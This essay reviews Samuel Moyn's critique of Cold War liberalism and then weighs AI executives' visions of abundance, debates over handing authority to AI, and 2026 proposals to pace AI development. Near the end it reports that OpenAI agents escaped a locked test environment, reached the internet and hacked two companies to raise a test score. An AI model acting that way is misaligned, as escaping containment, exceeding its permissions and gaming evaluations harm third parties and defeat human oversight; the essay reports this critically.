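The charge is therefore fair when applied to Berlin, who supported the welfare state and could have written a defence of it but never did. But it is wrong about 1950s liberal thought as a whole.

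### Neoliberalism and neoconservatism

Neoliberalism here means the turn toward lower taxes, privatisation and freer markets that Thatcher and Reagan led. The neoconservatives were American intellectuals, many of them once on the left, who turned against President Johnson's anti-poverty programmes in the 1960s and later favoured a forceful foreign policy.

Moyn states this charge in stronger and weaker versions. According to Holmes, Moyn writes in the book that Cold War liberalism "collapsed into neoliberalism", but also that its leading thinkers never personally embraced neoliberalism. He told Steinmetz-Jenkins that Cold War liberalism left liberals badly placed to resist neoliberalism. He told McIlhagga that he only wanted to show how close the two were, and that the change from one to the other had not been inevitable.

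Cold War liberals and free-market liberals were certainly close in some ways. In 1947 Popper attended the first meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, which Hayek had founded to revive free-market liberalism, though he had asked Hayek beforehand to invite some socialists. Moyn adds that both groups rejected Hegel and admired Lord Acton, the Victorian historian who said that power tends to corrupt. But these links don't show that one group produced the other. For that, Moyn would need to find politicians who used Berlin's arguments to justify cutting welfare, or liberals who stopped defending it because they had read Shklar. His reviewers don't report any. Bavaj, who admires the individual chapters, calls the chain of causes "somewhat tenuous".

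Moyn himself had challenged a claim of this kind in 2018, when he reviewed a book by Mark Lilla that blamed identity politics in universities for the decline of the Democratic Party. He argued that humanities professors have little power over national politics, and asked whether literary theorists were really more to blame for neoliberalism than Lawrence Summers, the economist who had been Bill Clinton's Treasury secretary. Johnson and Oh ask the same question of Moyn, since the six thinkers he criticizes are theorists, philosophers, a historian and a literature professor.

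Other causes are easier to document. David Bell mentions the decline of industry, the weakening of trade unions, and bleak public housing that left its tenants poor. He thinks such failures did as much as the Soviet threat to disillusion liberal intellectuals. Governments not particularly influenced by Moyn's six thinkers also turned to markets. In 1983 France's Socialist government gave up its programme of expansion during a run on the franc, and in 1984 a Labour government in New Zealand began freeing markets after a currency crisis.

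Rawls's example also weakens the charge. His defence of redistribution appeared nine years before Reagan's election and soon dominated academic political philosophy, but it didn't save the welfare state. Müller jokes that on Moyn's account we would live in a different world if only Berlin had given a big public lecture against neoliberalism by about 1969. In *Boston Review* Moyn says that the practical energy for reform had gone by the time Rawls published. This may well be true, but it suggests that this energy mattered more than the theory, as his critics have argued.

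Matthews adds that Clinton, Tony Blair and Barack Obama were optimists who shared little of Berlin's or Shklar's caution. Moyn had already suggested in answer to McAteer that Cold War liberalism cleared away more generous utopias and left room for a utopian faith in markets. That could have happened, though it is hard to think of evidence that would count against it.

The link with neoconservatism is better supported because some of the same people were involved. Irving Kristol, Himmelfarb's husband, moved from *Encounter* to neoconservatism. Moyn thinks Himmelfarb was close to neoconservatism from the beginning, because her early work on Acton treated the state as a murderous threat and Christianity as a defence against it. If so, her career doesn't show a liberal turning into a neoconservative.

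Cold War liberalism was one route into neoconservatism, but many of the people who might have taken it adopted other politics. David Bell's father, Daniel Bell, founded the journal *The Public Interest* with Kristol in 1965, yet still called himself a socialist in economics in 1978. Johnson and Oh make a similar point about Trilling, who inspired both Kristol and the poet Allen Ginsberg.

### Two readings of *After Utopia*

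Moyn takes Shklar as his guide through the period. He calls *After Utopia*, her 1957 study of how political thinkers lost hope, the greatest critique of Cold War liberalism ever written, and he wrote the foreword to a 2020 edition.

Holmes thinks Shklar would have been a very unwilling guide for Moyn. She traced political thinkers' loss of confidence back to the French Revolution, so she did not see the start of the Cold War as a turning point. She thought Marxism had begun by rejecting the Enlightenment, while Moyn thinks liberals gave up the Enlightenment when they turned against Marx's theory of history. She also thought Romanticism had led people away from politics, whereas Moyn regards it as a source of liberal hope. Holmes adds that Shklar criticized Talmon for blaming philosophers for political disasters, and that the same criticism applies equally to Moyn.

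Holmes is right about what Shklar's book says, but Moyn can borrow from it without accepting all of it. He takes from it the idea that the Enlightenment meant freeing human agency from authority and tradition, which doesn't depend on Shklar's view of the Romantics.

Shklar's *After Utopia* (1957) fits less well with Moyn's account of neoliberalism. The only liberals she accused of fatalism were Hayek and a few others, so she was already distinguishing free-market liberals from the rest, and Moyn needs to explain why he brings the two groups so close together again.

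### Empire and Zionism

In "White Freedom", his chapter on Arendt, Moyn argues that she and the Cold War liberals saw the West as a refuge for liberty and expected little from the rest of the world. In *Hannah Arendt among the Cold War Liberals* (Moyn, 2023) he places her beside Berlin, Popper and Talmon in this respect. She praised the American Revolution at length but neglected the Haitian Revolution of 1791–1804, in which enslaved people overthrew French rule. Moyn thinks these writers made a great exception for Zionism, tolerating in it the nationalism and violence that alarmed them in other movements.

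Reviewers have accepted much of this. Scialabba, in *Dangers and Enemies Everywhere*, repeats Moyn's judgement that the scepticism came partly from realism and partly from imperial and racist attitudes. Bavaj thinks the discussion of Zionism offers a new perspective because it shows that the same liberals could still believe in emancipation through a state. David Bell, who rejects most of the book, concedes that some of its subjects at least partly deserve to look bad here. He is right, and Arendt's essay on school desegregation is one example of why.

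The charge doesn't fit everyone equally. Berlin praised movements for self-government in his 1958 lecture. Aron argued in 1957 that France should accept Algerian independence, which infuriated many of his right-wing readers. Müller notes that Aron's attitude to Zionism also differed from that of Moyn's six. Arendt had worked for a Zionist organisation in the 1930s, but in the 1940s she opposed a Jewish state that the Arabs of Palestine had not agreed to.

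The accusation of a double standard fits Berlin best, because he was a Zionist all his life. He had strong reasons, since few countries had wanted to take in Jews who tried to escape the Nazis. But those reasons don't explain why other national movements deserved less sympathy. Some 700,000 Palestinians lost their homes in the war in which Israel was founded.

Johnson and Oh object, on different grounds, that Moyn describes liberals who lost interest in the wider world, while the students who used "Cold War liberal" as an insult in the 1960s were complaining about liberals who intervened in it too much. In April 1965, a month after beginning the sustained bombing of North Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson offered to develop the Mekong River on a scale that would dwarf the Tennessee Valley Authority. Bavaj points out that Moyn omits the modernisation theorists, who provided the ideas for such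 schemes. These social scientists believed that American aid and advice could turn poor countries into prosperous democracies.

Moyn's charge about empire also weakens his claim that Cold War liberals broke with an earlier liberalism. He writes that liberalism was entangled with world domination from the start, and David Bell replies that, if so, the Cold War can't have caused the problem. Moyn told Steinmetz-Jenkins that nineteenth-century liberals at least had a programme for the whole world, and asked whether it wasn't worse to treat the freedom of non-white peoples as a lost cause. It was probably not worse for the people concerned. Mill's doctrine helped justify ruling India without its consent, whereas a liberal in Oxford who expected the worst of independent India did little to prevent its independence. Moyn says elsewhere that he has no nostalgia for liberal imperialism. His best-founded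 charge concerns what the Cold War liberals failed to care about, but the older liberals were often worse.

### Whether they overreacted to the Soviet Union

Moyn writes that Cold War liberalism "overreacted to the threat the Soviets posed" and supplied a rationale for a struggle that killed millions unnecessarily. *The Bulwark* complains that he gives no reasons and doesn't say what the United States should have done when Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 or when North Korea invaded the South in 1950. David Bell asks what liberals were supposed to think of a government that had killed millions of its own citizens and imposed dictatorships across eastern Europe.

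Whether Cold War liberals overreacted depends on which fear we examine. People who feared in 1945 that Stalin would not allow free elections in Poland were right. But when Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, the Soviets had only a handful of missiles that could reach America, and the United States had more. The Vietnam War, which Berlin supported, killed well over a million people and ended in a communist victory anyway.

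Scialabba goes much further than Moyn. He argues that the two superpowers used each other as an excuse to control their own regions, and he lists fifteen countries, from Argentina to Uruguay, where the United States supported repressive governments. He is right that most Cold War liberals paid too little attention to this. But his view makes it hard to understand why thousands of Hungarians died in 1956 trying to leave the Soviet bloc.

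In *Boston Review* Moyn put the charge more gently. He said he could sympathise with people who had lived through Nazism and the early nuclear arms race, but wondered whether they had "overcorrected" by giving up on progress. This is different from accusing them of misjudging the enemy's strength, because someone can judge that accurately and still become too pessimistic about improving life at home. It has the same strengths and weaknesses as the charge that they abandoned emancipation.

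Stieb argues that Moyn rejects ideas he needs for his own argument about foreign policy. Moyn wants the United States to use less force abroad and is a fellow of the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for that. His book leaves out Reinhold Niebuhr, whose warning against Americans' belief in their own innocence would help his case. Niebuhr supported containing the Soviet Union, but he opposed the Vietnam War and doubted that the United States could remake distant societies in its own image. At home he defended welfare programmes and civil rights. Stieb concludes that no country, including one's own, should be trusted with overwhelming power.

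This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the tradition could only produce hawks, but it is less reassuring about how liberals behave in office. Hubert Humphrey, who had worked with Niebuhr in Americans for Democratic Action, defended the Vietnam War as Johnson's vice president. Liberal politicians were more ambitious abroad than the theorists advised, and they built more ambitious welfare states than Berlin's lecture would suggest.

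Holmes ends his review by asking why Moyn faults the Cold War liberals for responding to the dangers of their time but excuses the young for doing the same. Moyn praises a generation that worries about environmental disaster, and its view of the future is at least as dark as Berlin's. Moyn had given part of an answer the year before, when he told McIlhagga that fear can get people to act on the climate, but that it works only while it lasts and easily turns into resignation. He wanted the left to talk about its utopias much more openly, so he would probably give the young the same advice that he thinks Berlin's generation needed.

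### What Moyn would put in its place

Moyn says little about what should replace Cold War liberalism. He wants a free community of equals in which people can create their own lives, which Holmes finds "not very specific". Frame likes the book but also notes, in *Review of Samuel Moyn’s “Liberalism Against Itself”*, that Moyn doesn't try to picture the new liberalism. Charrayre thinks Moyn may turn readers away from the Cold War liberals without offering another model.

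Moyn told McAteer in an interview that he works in the tradition of the left Hegelians, radical followers of Hegel in the 1830s and 1840s who turned his philosophy against church and monarchy. From them he takes the idea of an "ethical state". Its citizens would have real duties to one another, such as paying taxes, and its purpose would be to let them express themselves creatively. He doesn't want the conformist bureaucracy that the New Left rebelled against. In another interview, he told McIlhagga that he hopes movement parties will return, because they build a lasting culture among their members instead of just asking for votes. He also hopes to see a renewal of the liberal socialism he associates with Jeremy Corbyn and Bernie Sanders.

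Moyn's proposals meet only part of Daniel Bell's test for a utopia, which requires a goal, a way to reach it and an account of what it would cost. Moyn describes the goal in general terms and suggests a kind of party to pursue it. He mentions taxes, but not how high they would be or what they would fund. In *Liberalism against Itself*, published in American Affairs, Patrick Deneen, a conservative critic who wants to replace liberalism altogether, sums up Moyn's view as the belief that liberalism has failed only because nobody has really tried it. That is a little unfair, since Moyn thinks earlier liberals got some important things right. But he denies that any earlier form of liberalism is ready to be revived, so he is asking readers to hope for something that nobody has yet described.

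Moyn has been more specific about institutions elsewhere. In 2022 he and the legal scholar Ryan Doerfler suggested in the *New York Times* that Congress might assert its authority over the Constitution and strip the Supreme Court and the Senate of most of their power. David Bell objects that Donald Trump might well approve of the plan. A sovereign legislature doesn't have to be tyrannical. In Britain, courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament and the House of Commons can override the House of Lords on most matters, yet voters regularly remove governments. But Viktor Orbán used his large parliamentary majority in Hungary to redraw the electoral districts, and anyone who wants to free Congress from other checks needs to explain what would stop its majority from doing the same.

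Müller has a different worry about making creative self-fashioning the purpose of politics, which is that many people would not choose such a life. A nurse who wants steady work and evenings with her children isn't failing to be free, and she could fairly object to a state that treated her as if she were. Müller draws on the German philosopher Elif Özmen, who argues that a liberal state must be able to justify itself to everyone who lives under it, whatever their idea of a good life.

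Moyn could reply that the state would only provide the conditions for self-creation, such as good schools, free time and a secure income, and let people use them as they like. This would answer the objection, and the nurse would benefit as much as a novelist. It would also bring him close to Popper and Shklar, who proposed similar guarantees.

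## AI companies' promises of abundance, 2024–2026

Samuel Moyn asked liberals to hope for more but said little about what to hope for. The heads of the largest AI companies have been much more specific. Since 2024 they have published several accounts of a future in which AI ends scarcity, disease or the need to work. None of them governs a country, and most of them warn against concentrated power. But their ambition is larger than the Tennessee Valley Authority's was, because they expect their own products to change nearly every part of life within a decade or so.

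### Amodei's two essays

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He meant systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and run in millions of copies at once. He thought they could defeat most diseases and perhaps cure most mental illness. In what he called a dream scenario, poor countries' economies would grow by 20% a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. At that rate, an income of $2,000, his figure for the region, would grow to about $12,400 in ten years, which is close to China's, but to only about $5,000 in five.

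Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to hold the lead in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries, gain military superiority, and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He wanted AI to assist judges without replacing them. He did not think governments should turn economic policy over to an AI, and he thought it wrong to force AI's benefits on people who refuse them.

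Fifteen months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei set out what could go wrong. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI, he argued, would remove that limit. The actors he feared most were, in order, the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies. He also worried that ordinary citizens would lose influence once the economy could run without them.

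He named more checks this time. He wanted a firm ban on using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, by constitutional amendment if necessary, and suggested that branches of government other than the executive might oversee military AI. He thought AI companies could publicly promise not to do things such as stockpile weapons. He also favoured higher taxes on the rich, and wrote that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

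### Altman, OpenAI and Musk

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, partly because robots would build more robots and datacentres. He admitted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but expected the world to get rich so quickly that governments could try policies they could never afford before. He wanted developers first to make sure that AI systems pursue "what we collectively really want", and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He said society should set broad limits on its use, but named no institution that would do so.

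OpenAI supplied some of the missing detail in April 2026 with a 13-page paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. Its proposals, listed in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, include a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in AI's profits, heavier taxes on capital, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. OpenAI also proposed outside audits of the most capable models, a system for reporting accidents, and legal limits on how governments use AI.

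OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* concedes that if a few people control AI and reap its benefits, "we will have failed to deliver on its promise". Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that many readers were asking how far to trust OpenAI's motives. They had some reason to ask, since OpenAI had lobbied California's governor to veto a bill with provisions for audits and accident reports similar to the paper's, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*.

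Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said at an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would be optional in ten to twenty years and that money would eventually stop being relevant. He compared working in that future to growing vegetables that one could more easily buy. The month before, he had told Tesla's investors that he didn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he kept a strong influence over the company. He added that shareholders should still be able to fire him if he went insane. That would be a check on his power, but only people who own Tesla shares could use it.

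### The dispute over handover

On 25 November, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems, giving them the final say on decisions that people or elected bodies now make. Their case resembles a common argument for self-driving cars, that people should drive less once the cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide looks irrational or even unethical. The article also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

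Anthropic's competitors had already publicly taken the opposite side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Axios that the pro-handover view was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed the prospect.

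Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it was often desirable to let it drive a car or design a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Madison Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

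The evidence about Anthropic's staff comes from unnamed people, and the executives who criticised the idea sell competing products. Amodei's accusation against them is fairly plausible, since OpenAI sells agents that work with little supervision and Altman has written that the industry is "building a brain for the world".

Amodei sensibly distinguishes governing from doing tasks, but he has not always kept to that distinction. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day run the economy and give out resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. He offered this as one possibility among several, said that the judgement would ultimately derive from human values, and thought all the options had plenty of problems. Still, deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, so if no elected body could overrule the systems, this arrangement would hand much of government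 to them.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely makes the more basic objection that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build a machine meant to replace human labour, and that nobody voted for this. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but Lovely points out that the company decides what to do with such advice. He also quotes Amodei as saying that legislatures might contribute to those principles one day, but not yet, because they are too slow. In September 2026 Amodei told CBS that he favoured "some kind of joint governance" by democratic governments, which would take years to set up, though he expects powerful AI much sooner.

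The history of the car and the internet doesn't answer Lovely's objection that nobody voted for AI. Nobody voted for them either, and legislatures regulated both after people had begun using them, but Amodei expects AI to spread faster than cars did and thinks it is more dangerous. Lovely goes too far when he adds that no public would ever choose the project. A country with many sick and elderly people might well vote for it, which is a reason to ask them.

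### How these visions differ from earlier utopias

Arendt's and Talmon's accounts of terror are of very little use for understanding Anthropic or OpenAI, because AI companies have no secret police and cannot imprison people who stop using their products. The accounts may be more useful for understanding a government that acquired the same technology, which is what Amodei fears most.

Customers also choose these products freely and can switch companies, whereas a Ukrainian peasant in 1932 could not sell his grain to a different state. But a customer's consent doesn't cover everyone the product affects. An accountant who has never used a chatbot can lose her job because her clients prefer one. Competition can even make refusal harder, as Hobhouse saw with working hours, because a rival that has replaced its junior staff may undercut a firm that wants to keep them.

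Competition between AI companies may not last either. Amodei worries about a "runaway advantage", in which the leader uses each generation of AI to build the next and nobody can catch up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude was already writing over 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Rival companies also use AI to write code, so that figure doesn't show that any company will stay ahead for good.

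Unusually, the company leaders who promise abundance also warn about themselves. Soviet planners did not publish essays listing their own ministries among the dangers to freedom. Amodei writes that it is dangerous to see companies as "unilaterally shaping the world", or to treat technology in religious terms. Such warnings don't restrain anyone by themselves, but critics can quote them when a company does what its founder warned about.

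The visions aren't full blueprints either. Amodei says that nobody has yet done a good job of imagining how an economy would work once AI can do nearly everything. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, defends OpenAI's paper partly on this ground. He grants that readers should suspect a company of serving its own interests, but he thinks politicians have offered nothing as comprehensive, and he treats the paper as the start of a conversation that they should now take over. Amodei defends his first essay in a similar way, arguing, much as Walzer did to Shklar, that fear can't motivate people enough and that they need hope too.

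### Trying the plans in parts

Popper would have asked whether a government could introduce these plans one piece at a time and drop the pieces that fail. OpenAI's policy ideas do well on this test, even though the company introduced them by saying incremental updates "won't be enough". A country could adopt portable benefits without a wealth fund, or raise unemployment support automatically when disruption from AI passes a set threshold, and then see whether this helped. OpenAI also invites people to "refine, challenge, or choose among" the ideas through democratic politics. Together the ideas would form a very large programme, perhaps as large as the New Deal, but voters could still stop it.

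The medical promises do even better. Each new drug attacks a particular disease and has to pass trials before doctors can prescribe it.

All twenty of OpenAI's ideas assume that companies will build superintelligence, which is much harder to try in parts. A company can withdraw a model overnight, but its customers can't as easily rehire the people they dismissed or recover their skills.

The speed is also a problem. Amodei hopes for a century of progress in a decade, and he concedes in a footnote that this is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb. He explains that some experiments will always take time because intelligence can't make cells grow faster. Children also take time to grow up, so finding out how five-year-olds taught mainly by AI turn out at thirty would take 25 years. At ten times the usual pace of change, the world would by then have gone through 250 years' worth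 of development, and the answer would come too late to help most of the children taught in the meantime.

Popper also warned against people who claim to know where history is heading. James O'Sullivan, who teaches at University College Cork, applied a similar criticism to AI in Noema's *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), arguing that talk of an inevitable superintelligence serves the companies building it. Amodei's second essay gives O'Sullivan some support, since it says that powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor" and that the idea of substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable". Eight months later Amodei was calling for the ability to slow it down deliberately. He may have been right to change his mind, but a voter who had believed him in January would have thought the public had no choice to make about whether to build powerful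 AI or slow it down.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

Oakeshott's cookery example is a weaker argument against today's AI models than against earlier computers, which followed only written rules. Developers train the models on enormous numbers of examples, a process Amodei compares to "growing" something rather than building it. A model can write a tactful letter of condolence although nobody has given it a complete set of rules for tact, so it has picked up some of what Oakeshott called practical knowledge, or at least a good imitation of it.

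AI systems have learned mainly from what people wrote down or recorded. A head cook who can tell from a waiter's face that the dining room is in trouble has usually left no record of how he knows. AI systems that work in kitchens and offices may eventually learn this too, so it would be unwise to rest the case on what they can't do.

Oakeshott's argument applies better to the people AI replaces. In offices, the kind of apprenticeship he described usually happens in junior jobs, and Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A hypothetical firm of 100 lawyers that loses five to retirement every year and hires no juniors would have no lawyers after twenty years. For most of that time, its work might look better than ever, because senior lawyers would still be there to catch the AI's mistakes.

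Losing a skill isn't always bad. It matters most where people have to check the machine's work, and institutions can deliberately preserve the skill there. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because relying too much on the autopilot could weaken their ability to take over. A hospital could have young doctors diagnose some patients before seeing the AI's answer. This would take time, and a hospital under pressure to save money would be tempted to skip it.

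### Whose values an AI would balance

Near the end of his first essay, Amodei writes that many attempts to imagine a good world "inevitably lead roughly here". He thinks simple intuitions about fairness and autonomy, followed to their conclusions, lead to democracy, the rule of law and Enlightenment values. This sounds much like the monism Berlin attacked. But Amodei also says his vision contains political choices "that not everyone will agree with", and his best examples are evils that nearly everyone recognises, such as children dying of preventable diseases. A pluralist can agree with him about those, and Berlin himself believed there was a minimum that any decent society must meet.

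Abundance would settle conflicts caused only by scarcity, such as which patient gets a dialysis machine. Parents' freedom to give their children every advantage would still conflict with an equal start for all, even if AI produced a cheap drug that made children smarter.

Altman's aim of building AI that pursues "what we collectively really want" is harder to reconcile with pluralism. His example of social media feeds is reasonable. They exploit people's short-term desires to keep them scrolling, and many of those people wish they would stop. Because the wish is their own, a system that helped them stop would not be forcing anything on them. But if a system, or the company that trains it, decides what people really want over their objections, it commits the abuse of positive liberty that Berlin feared.

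The word "collectively" adds a further problem, which the invented societies from the discussion of Berlin illustrate. Society A scored 8 on liberty and 3 on equality, and society B scored 5 and 6. Suppose that half of a system's users give liberty 90% of the weight and the other half give it 10%. The first group scores A at 7.5 and B at 5.1, while the second scores A at 3.5 and B at 5.9. If the system averages everyone's weights, it gives liberty 50% and scores both societies at 5.5, even though every user strongly prefers one of them.

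A tiny change in whom the company surveys would also change the result. If 51% of the people it asked belonged to the first group, the system would favour A for everybody. One vote can also decide an election, but the losers know they lost and can try again in a few years. Users of an AI system might not know that anyone had asked the question.

Developers can avoid much of this by using more than one set of weights. Altman wants AI to be "extremely personalized" and to give users a lot of freedom within limits that society sets. That would work well for private matters, where a monk and a merchant could each get good advice about how to live. Personalization doesn't help with decisions that bind everyone, such as tax rates or who receives the profits from AI, because a country can't have a different tax system for each citizen's philosophy.

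Pluralism also shows what is wrong with the argument from self-driving cars. Passengers want to arrive alive, so we can compare drivers by counting crashes. We have no similar measure for judging a budget that trades schools against pensions. A more intelligent machine may find better ways to reach a goal, but it doesn't make people agree on which goals to pursue.

### Labourers without labour

In the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt expected automation to empty the factories within a few decades and free people from the burden of labour. She worried that modern people had learned to see themselves as jobholders and had forgotten the higher activities that would make this freedom worth having. She thought nothing could be worse than the resulting "society of laborers without labor".

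The developers' answers to this mostly concern private life. Amodei thinks meaning comes mainly from relationships. He says he enjoys swimming and video games although others are much better at them, and he expects people to spend years on difficult projects for their own sake. Altman observes that a farmer from a thousand years ago would consider many of our jobs fake, and he hopes future jobs will look even more fake to us and still satisfy the people who do them. They are probably right that an AI's skill needn't spoil anyone's hobbies, since people went on playing chess after computers became better at it.

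Arendt would have noticed that these answers leave out political participation, since swimming and chess don't give anyone a say in how their city is run. A generous AI economy could draw people out of public life, as she thought benevolent tyrants had done. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* contrasts a "sovereign citizen" with a "well-cared-for pet". According to Madison Mills, Musk recently repeated his forecast that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors".

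We have some evidence about what people do when their work disappears. In the early 1930s researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before and took less part in politics. They were also very poor, so the study doesn't show what free time does to people with a good income. Pensioners are more encouraging, since in most democracies they vote at higher rates than the young. But other people's work still keeps their societies going, and politicians compete for their votes.

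The most serious difficulty is that people could lose power if their work were no longer needed. A large part of power in Arendt's sense, which is people's ability to act together, is their ability to stop cooperating. Black residents could put pressure on Montgomery's bus company in 1955 because they were most of its passengers. Amodei makes the same point in his second essay when he says that democracy rests on the economy's need for the whole population. People whom no employer needs can't strike. They can still vote, march and refuse to obey, and they may have much more time for all three, but a government with machines to do its work would have less reason to give in.

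Amodei also suggests that AI could help citizens find common ground and resolve their conflicts. Such a tool might bring more people into politics, especially those who hate public meetings. But it would defeat Arendt's purpose if it worked out the compromise and left citizens only to approve it.

### Who could stop the companies

Shklar would have asked who could stop Amodei and Altman, or their successors, if they did not mean well. She would have paid little attention to the two men's actual intentions.

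Amodei writes that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be good enough for AI companies, because its purpose is to protect shareholders. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have added unusual safeguards. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the company, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware extracted 20 concessions before they let OpenAI reorganise. The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI can halt a model's release on safety grounds.

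The nonprofit's powers may be less useful than they look. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power by dismissing Altman. Nearly all the employees, many of whom had a financial stake in the company, threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board resigned. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the influence of profit-seeking shareholders but remained exposed to other profit-seekers, including staff with equity and the big technology firms that supply their resources. Weiss (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, is sceptical of such structures for a similar reason, since outsiders appointed to protect a company's mission often have too little leverage or expertise.

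Employees who can defeat a board could also restrain a chief executive, but they might not do so if the dangerous decision were also the profitable one.

Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* argues for dispersing the technology itself and warns of "the seeds of tyranny" in any singularity that revolves around one company. This is a good argument for letting customers switch services and take their data with them. Dispersal is weaker as a general remedy, because a model can't be withdrawn once anyone can copy it.

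If governments restrain the companies, something must also restrain the governments. Amodei's coalition of democracies would hold overwhelming military power over countries whose citizens have no vote in it. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Iraqis might see the period that followed less favourably, because the democracies' unrivalled power also made it possible to invade their country in 2003. Ball opens his OpenAI blog, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can restrain power. Madison's answer was to set rival institutions against each other.

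Even a plan to share the wealth could concentrate power. OpenAI's paper leaves open how to pay for the Public Wealth Fund, but Gardels notes Altman's proposal that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year. If each company issued new shares and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28. Whoever appointed the fund's managers would then control the largest companies in the country. Gardels mentions individual accounts for all citizens as another way to share the returns. These would disperse the votes as well as the money, unless people all let the same manager vote for them.

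## Whether distrust of power would forbid coordination on AI, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a test of their hacking skills. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its own training, and Sam Altman said that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare.

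An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, which is the problem Hobhouse saw with working hours. Slowing all the companies down seems to require an authority that every developer must obey. Cold War liberals feared such authorities, and this one would control a technology that its makers expect to change nearly every part of life.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks that people who reject restraint altogether are in effect planning for humanity to die if survival turns out to require restraint. But he also worries that many international schemes for restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development.

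### The power each proposal would create

In June Dario Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and proposed, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that outside testers examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release only if the tests found an unacceptable risk from one of these dangers. Amodei also wanted protection against favouritism, since a president could otherwise declare a company's models dangerous because its executives had criticised him. Officials could most easily stretch the danger from automated research, because almost any very capable model can help with research.

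The same essay also proposes limits on the government. Amodei suggested that judges or a legal panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in the case.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported the number of signatures the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) soon put it at 1,324. According to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI, so that the world could choose to buy time. Carlsmith had called this "building the brakes". The signatories did not say who should be able to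 use the tools.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. Supervisors already work inside banks in this way. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree, with their governments' support, on limits to the pace of progress, and wanted those governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

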